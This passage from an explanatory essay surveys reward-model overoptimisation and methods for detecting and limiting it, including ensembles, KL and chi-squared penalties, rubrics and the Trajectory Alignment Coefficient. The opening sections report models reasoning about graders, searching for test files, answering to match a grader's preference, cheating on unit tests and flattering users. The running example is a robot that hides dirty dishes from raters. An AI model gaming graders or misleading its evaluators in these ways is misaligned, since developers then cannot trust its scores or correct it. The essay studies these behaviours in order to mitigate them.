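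According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt mentioned no grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This doesn't necessarily show that the model was aiming at the score, because a model could also use that representation to understand the task better. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, but that their misalignment remains "somewhat incoherent". That seems a fair description of agents that sometimes chase scores but have no settled aim governing everything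 they do.

### Why training might favour a general aim

If reward-seeking does grow during training, what drives it? Start with a single trait. Suppose 20% of a model's runs include reasoning about the grader, and these runs earn 0.7 on average while the others earn 0.6. If one round of training multiplies the probability of each run by exp(reward), and rewards vary little within each group, the share of runs with such reasoning becomes

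0.2e^0.7 / (0.2e^0.7 + 0.8e^0.6) ≈ 21.6%

After 50 rounds with the same advantage, it would be 97%. A small but steady difference in reward is enough to cause this, even if nobody rewards the reasoning on purpose.

This leaves out competition from narrower habits that earn just as much reward. *Physics of RL* studies that competition in a toy mathematical model and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit such as "in this kind of task, check for an empty list" can be strengthened only when training includes that kind of task. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, only 100 updates can strengthen that habit, while all 10,000 can strengthen "work out what the grader checks". In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still outcompete the narrower habits if the training is varied enough.

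Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) extends this from toy models towards real ones. It presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for separating and measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework leads to the same prediction: for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models.

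The prediction is a problem for developers because varied training is also the usual remedy for bad habits. A reward model trained on wet floors with many causes is less likely to confuse mopping with spilling, and an agent trained in many kitchens is less likely to rely on the layout of one. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, the same variety also favours an agent that looks for the grader's preferences, because those are among the few things all the kitchens share. But the framework describes pressures on traits that already occur, so it does not imply that a given training run will produce a reward-seeker. The Olmo result suggests that some runs may not.

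### Learned reward models and automatic graders

Most of this evidence concerns automatic graders that run tests on code. Højmark and colleagues' definition of a grader includes reward models, but the grader in their documents scored code automatically, and the cheating models from Redwood had trained on unit tests. No experiment here shows that training on people's grades of whole episodes makes an agent pursue the grade.

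There are reasons to expect a difference. A coding agent can often find the file that contains the tests, and some of the o3 checkpoints searched for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, describes a checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number, saw a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4. A reward model fitted to human scores is a network on the developers' computers, and the agent normally has no file to open, so it has to infer from general knowledge what the reward model scores highly.

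A language model can predict that people like confident explanations, tidy rooms and praise, so it could aim at raters' approval without ever seeing the reward model. Marks and colleagues (2025) used invented documents to teach a model what reward models supposedly prefer, and the model then acted on those preferences. However, they had also deliberately trained it to exploit some of them, so their study shows that a language model can pursue a reward model's preferences, but not that ordinary training leads it to do so.

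Reward-seeking is also harder to recognise when the scores come from people. A coding agent that edits its tests is plainly not serving the user. But when the user is the rater, as with the thumbs-up button, an agent that aims at the score will behave the same in almost every conversation as one that aims to please the user. GPT-4o's flattery could have come from either aim, or just from a learned habit of agreeing.

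The theory applies to learned rewards more readily than the experiments do. The policy-gradient update uses only the reward's value, so the calculation above is the same whether that value comes from a test suite or from a model fitted to grades. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent trained on such a sum could learn to think about both, and Højmark and colleagues expect the result to depend on the setting. A model trained on people's ratings of its conversations may attend most to what earns reward in conversation, and their coding tests would not have detected this.

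## What narrows the gap, and how can designers check?

Most remedies reduce the reward model's errors in predicting raters' scores, but not the raters' own errors. They can stop training from favouring an agent that spreads a white cloth over the dishes, but not one that hides dirty dishes in a cupboard no rater opens.

### Grading the agent's current behaviour

New grades help because training makes the reward model's worst mistakes easier to find. In the earlier example with 1,000 kinds of run, a random test would probably miss the one overrated kind. After training, the robot produces almost only runs of that kind, so the first new grade reveals the mistake.

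In an early example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a Pong agent that received all its feedback at the start learned to play endless volleys. In the standard method, people gave feedback throughout training, but much of it still came early. The number of questions they answered per step roughly halved as the number of steps the agent had taken doubled. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward model from the beginning and left some feedback for behaviour that appeared later.

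*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which feedback collected during training reduced overoptimisation in language models, but adds that such feedback is often too expensive to collect. Watching and grading 100 runs of 20 minutes each, in each of ten rounds, would take a rater about 330 hours.

With so few grades available, it matters which runs the rater sees. The ranking method R4, by Kharyal and colleagues, keeps the 50 most recent runs and draws some from those with high predicted returns and the rest from those with lower ones. From each run it takes either a random segment or the segment with the highest predicted return. Behaviour that the model scores too highly would show up in the runs with high predicted returns, but a rater who saw only those would never correct the model when it scores a good run too low. The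 exact sampling method may not matter much, since R4 usually did about as well without it.

New grades can't correct an error that the rater repeats. They also come after the robot has acted, which is too late if it has already ruined the pan.

### Using several reward models

Developers can fit several reward models to the same grades and distrust any run on which the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the models' outputs: the mean, the lowest output, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The example below applies each rule to two runs of the kitchen robot, using invented outputs and a multiple of 0.5.

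| Run | Outputs of five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washes the dishes | 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.79 |
| Covers them with a cloth | 2.4, 3.1, 4.0, 4.6, 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.37 |

The mean can't separate the runs, while both cautious rules favour washing.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment with open models. In one version they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seed. When the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and kept the best, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the five models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules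 did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly lowering performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study with human-labelled data, was less encouraging. For each task and model size, the researchers built 25 reward models from five separate pretraining runs, with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest summarisation models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidate answers, they ranked different answers first more than half the time.

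This variety made ensembles useful. In best-of-n sampling for summarisation, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The rate rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

But some errors were common to every reward model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about 50% of its answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the human-labelled data. Summaries doubled in length. No model marked these changes down, so the ensemble had no disagreement to penalise. They suggest that training can move the policy so far from the labelled data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

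A theoretical result fits both sets of findings. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if the reward models' errors are zero on average, training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward. The problem persists where the models share errors, just as averaging many ratings doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share.

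Graded scores have a practical advantage in ensembles. Reward models fitted to comparisons can differ by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so picking the lowest of their outputs is meaningless unless developers correct for that constant, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. Models fitted by regression to a common grading scale don't have this problem, but models fitted only to the order of the grades, as in R4, would first need a common scale. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles also need more memory and computation.

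### Limiting the optimiser

Developers can also keep the reward model as it is and optimise it less. The simplest way is to stop training early, but that requires knowing when the intended value starts to fall. For the robot, inspectors could open the cupboards after 50 runs at each of several stages of training, and the developers could keep the version with the highest average grade. If individual inspection grades have a standard deviation of 1.2, each stage's average has a standard error of 0.17, so the inspectors would notice a fall of half a grade but could easily miss a fall of 0.1.

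A penalty for leaving the starting policy needs no inspections during training, though somebody still has to choose its strength. (For the related question of a total KL budget, Aouad and colleagues propose a limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.)

#### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each run's probability by exp(reward/β), so errors in the reward have an exponential effect. Overrating a run by 2 grades multiplies its relative probability by about 7 when β is 1 and about 3,000 when β is 0.25.

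Huang and colleagues propose adding a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio of new to old probability instead of its logarithm. If w is the factor by which training multiplies a behaviour's probability, the ideal policy then satisfies

w + log w = (reward − c)/β

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. For large w the logarithm hardly matters, so w grows roughly in proportion to the reward. Rewards that range from 0 to R can raise a probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone.

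Suppose the robot covers the dishes with a cloth in 0.1% of its runs, and the reward model gives those runs a 5 and all others a 1. With the KL penalty at β = 0.5, the share of runs that use the cloth rises to 75%. With the combined penalty at the same β, it rises only to 0.7%, and β would have to fall to about 0.005 for it to reach 75%. The combined penalty would limit a rare but excellent way of cleaning just as much, because it depends on how unusual a behaviour is, not on whether the reward model is wrong about it.

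Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a training method based on this penalty. The number of comparisons it needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. For a policy that always does one thing, that number is inversely proportional to how often the starting policy did it, so matching something the starting policy did 1% of the time takes about 50 times as many comparisons as matching something it did half the time. For direct preference optimisation, the number depends instead on the worst-covered policy it might choose. The guarantee assumes that people's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to the true reward, which is not the case when raters never open the cupboards.

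#### Penalising where the agent ends up

Laidlaw and colleagues change both the penalty's formula and what it measures. The usual penalty compares the action probabilities of the new policy with those of the starting policy. Because small changes in action can add up, their penalty instead compares how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time had similar action probabilities to the starting policy, but the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

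The table shows the true reward after training on a flawed proxy. Each figure is the median of five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Starting policy | KL, actions | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
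| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For glucose, nearly all the improvement came from comparing situations instead of actions alone, and the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered little. On the grid, most of the improvement came from using chi-squared. In the pandemic simulation, the agent fell far short of what an agent trained on the true reward would have achieved, whichever penalty was used.

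Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model to write single responses, where the two ways of measuring departure from the starting policy are equivalent. The model scored 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, against 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL result varied more between runs, so this is only a small point in favour of chi-squared.

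These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen using the true reward. A developer who has only human grades can't do that without extra inspections. The theory suggests a strength of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the starting policy and r is its correlation with the true reward, but r is also unknown. The method is also harder to run because nobody can directly calculate how much the situations visited by the two policies differ. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this difference with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

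Designers can adjust only the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling, because the method has no penalty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it suffers from reward hacking when this number is large. They also give a cautious alternative that rejects some candidates at random, and prove that its performance does not fall as the number of candidates grows.

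### Changing what raters score

Unlike the remedies above, replacing one overall grade with a detailed rubric can reduce the raters' own errors. If the rubric includes "Is anything in the cupboards dirty?", the rater has to open them. Separate questions may also stop a shiny counter from raising the mark for a greasy pan.

Absolute criteria help when a comparison would mislead. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a chatbot answer that first refuses a harmful request, then gives the harmful instructions. A rater might prefer this answer to one that gives the same instructions without the refusal, but both should fail a safety criterion.

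The evidence on training with rubrics is promising but indirect. Finer criteria helped in the medical experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but a language model both wrote the criteria and judged the results.

The agent can satisfy the list while doing worse on whatever the list omits. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this with a single criterion when they trained a model to write summaries that were consistent with the source text. The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The robot could pass "No food left out" by throwing the food away. Adding "No edible food in the bin" would rule that out, but the developers would first have to foresee the problem or see it happen.

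How developers combine the answers into a grade also matters. If washed dishes, clean surfaces and unbroken crockery earn one point each, the robot can make up for a broken plate by wiping the table. Capping the grade whenever the robot breaks something avoids this. Developers can also address narrower faults by asking raters how much they would pay for an improvement, adding absolute anchors, correcting noisy labels or rounding the model's output.

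### Checks before training

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy on grades they held back from its training. This takes little effort, and a model that fails is not worth training an agent on. But passing shows little about what will happen when an agent optimises the model's output, as the 25 reward models with nearly equal accuracy showed. Developers can make the check harder by holding back a whole kind of run, such as every run with a wet floor, instead of a random sample. They can also report the error separately for the runs with the highest outputs, because training will favour those.

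Developers can also easily test the reward model with edited recordings. If they add 20 steps of standing still to a finished run, the predicted grade should not rise. An increase would show that the model rewards lingering, before any robot learned to exploit this.

#### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A reward function can be checked against a person's ranking of runs without any known true reward. The measure that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose for this is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It takes pairs of runs that a person has ranked and counts how often the reward function agrees:

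coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The four kitchen runs from the beginning show how much the result depends on which runs are scored and who scores them. The reward model's output was 3.8 for run A, where the robot washed the dishes, 4.7 for B, where it hid them, 4.9 for C, where it covered them, and 1.2 for D, where it stopped early.

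| Runs | Reference | P | Q | Y | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | Rater's scores (4, 5, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C, D | Rater's scores (4, 5, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C, D | Intended objective (4, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −0.24 |

The model looks perfect on the runs that people graded. Adding the white cloth exposes the model's error, but only a person who knows what is in the cupboard can expose the rater's error. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend using runs with clearly different kinds of behaviour, which they produced by partly training agents on different reward functions.

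The coefficient can also compare uncertain prospects. In the paper's driving example, a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the function agrees with such a person on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Comparisons like this provide information that grades for single runs don't, and could separate the two reward functions in the earlier R4 example, which disagreed about a steady policy and an erratic one.

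Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who chose the better of two reward functions for a small grid-world task. They chose correctly 65% of the time from the functions alone and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human error. In this task, coefficients from 12 runs closely tracked those from 1,200, but 12 may not be enough for a kitchen, where many more things can go wrong than in a four-by-four grid.

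*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder follow-up, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander, guided by an expert's choices between video clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The size of this advantage is very uncertain, because the groups had six and five people and the standard errors were 18 and 20 points.

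The same paper turns a smooth version of the coefficient into a loss for fitting reward models. Each pair's contribution to this loss is capped, so a few wrongly labelled pairs can't dominate it. In the idealised limit, random labelling errors don't change the best-fitting reward function, provided that people label each pair correctly more often than not. The case of the hidden dishes doesn't meet that condition. Developers who fit a model this way should also compute the coefficient on separate pairs, because the fitting is designed to raise it on the training pairs.

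#### Distances between reward functions

Other measures calculate the distance between two reward functions without training an agent on either. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) list two, by Gleave and colleagues and by Wulfe and colleagues, and point out that both need a known true reward for comparison. Both are therefore useful in simulations, where researchers know the true reward.

In a real project, developers could still measure the distance between two fitted models, for example before and after a new round of grading. A large distance means at least one of them is wrong, but a small distance is only weakly reassuring, since both may have learned the same error. The coefficient can also compare two models, with one model's ranking in place of the person's.

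#### Forecasting the effect of training

Perhaps the most informative check before training is to inspect runs from the starting policy and calculate what optimisation would do to them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a formula for this. If u is the inspection grade and r the reward model's output, an ideal policy with a KL penalty of strength β changes the average of u by

covariance of u and exp(r/β)/E, where E is the average of exp(r/β)

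Both averages use the starting policy's runs, so the developers can compute them without training anything. In effect, they reweight the inspected runs the way training would.

Suppose 70% of the starting runs are ordinary (output 3, inspection 3), 29% are thorough (4 and 4), and in 1% the robot hides the dishes (5 and 1).

| Strength of penalty | Average output | Average inspection grade |
|---|---|---|
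| Starting policy | 3.31 | 3.27 |
| β = 1 | 3.60 | 3.41 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.95 | 3.31 |
| β = 0.25 | 4.63 | 2.06 |

The developers could tell from the forecast not to go far below β = 1, but only if the runs they inspected included one of the rare ones with hidden dishes. If they inspected only 100 runs, there would be a 37% chance that none contained hidden dishes, and the forecast would then show only improvement. The forecast also describes an ideal optimiser. In the paper's experiments, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while common training algorithms fell well short of it.

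### Checks after training

People can judge what the trained agent does only after training. Ordinary raters should then grade a sample of new runs, mixed with old ones in random order so that their expectations don't affect the result, to check whether the reward model still predicts their grades. A second group with more time or information should grade the same runs to check whether the ordinary raters are right. In their experiment, Wen and colleagues could measure how often the trained models misled their evaluators only because the correct answers were known.

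The judges need to be independent of the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained models with a larger reward model fitted to the same human data and with a separate language model that was not trained on those data. They found more reward hacking when they used the separate model. Human inspectors who learned the job from the original raters may miss the same problems as those raters.

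### A worked case

In an invented example, the reward model's average score for the kitchen robot's runs rises from 3.8 before training to 4.7 afterwards. Inspectors open the cupboards and take as long as they like, and their average falls from 3.7 to 3.1. They mark quality from 0 to 100, and the developers convert the marks to the 1-to-5 grade scale so that the middle of each grade's band equals that grade (10 becomes 1 and 90 becomes 5).

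The fall of 0.6 is probably real. With 100 runs from each policy and a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between the two inspection averages has a standard error of 0.17, so the fall is about 3.5 standard errors.

If the bands are equally wide, coarse grades can't be the whole explanation either. Correct rounding moves a run's grade by at most half a grade, so the change in the average grade can differ from the change in quality by at most one grade. Here the modelled grade rose by 0.9 while quality fell by 0.6, a difference of 1.5.

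To find the other causes, the developers score the same 100 trained runs in several ways. For one of these, they fit a second reward model to the original grades, but this model takes the whole run as input instead of adding up rewards for steps.

| Who or what scores the trained runs | Average | Difference from the row above | What the difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 4.7 | | |
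| Whole-run reward model | 4.6 | 0.1 | Division among steps |
| Ordinary raters, grades 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 0.1 | Noise in the original grades, or unfamiliar runs |
| Ordinary raters, marks from 0 to 100 | 4.4 | 0.1 | Coarse grades |
| Inspectors | 3.1 | 1.3 | Misled raters |

The differences add up to the full gap of 1.6, and most of it comes from the difference between the ordinary raters' grades and the inspectors' grades. The models in an ensemble fitted to the original grades would probably all have predicted about 4.5, and new grades from the same raters would have confirmed that figure.

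The inspectors had more time and more access than ordinary raters. To test the effect of access alone, the developers let ordinary raters open the cupboards but gave them no extra time. If the raters' average score drops to 3.3, access accounts for most of the error. The developers should then add the cupboards to the rubric, regrade some runs in which dishes were hidden, refit the reward model, and restart training from an earlier policy.

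If the ordinary raters had instead given the trained runs 3.2, close to the inspectors' 3.1, the fault would lie mainly in the reward model. If the whole-run model also gave about 3.2, the likely cause would be the division among steps, and the developers should check whether the robot has started to linger or repeat rewarded actions.

If the whole-run model still gave 4.6, the developers would have to find out whether noisy grades or unfamiliar behaviour was responsible. They could have several more people grade the original training runs, refit the model to the average grades and score the trained robot's runs again. A drop towards 3.2 would point to noise in the original grades. If the score stayed near 4.6, the original runs probably contained too little of the robot's current behaviour, and the developers should have people grade the trained robot's runs. This test is better than checking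 for disagreement within an ensemble, which either problem can produce.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the developers should also look at individual runs, starting with those where two rows of the table differ most. If they add the inspectors' grades to the training data, they need to keep some inspections out of it or find inspectors who look in different places, because otherwise the next robot may learn to hide things where the current inspectors don't look, such as in the oven.
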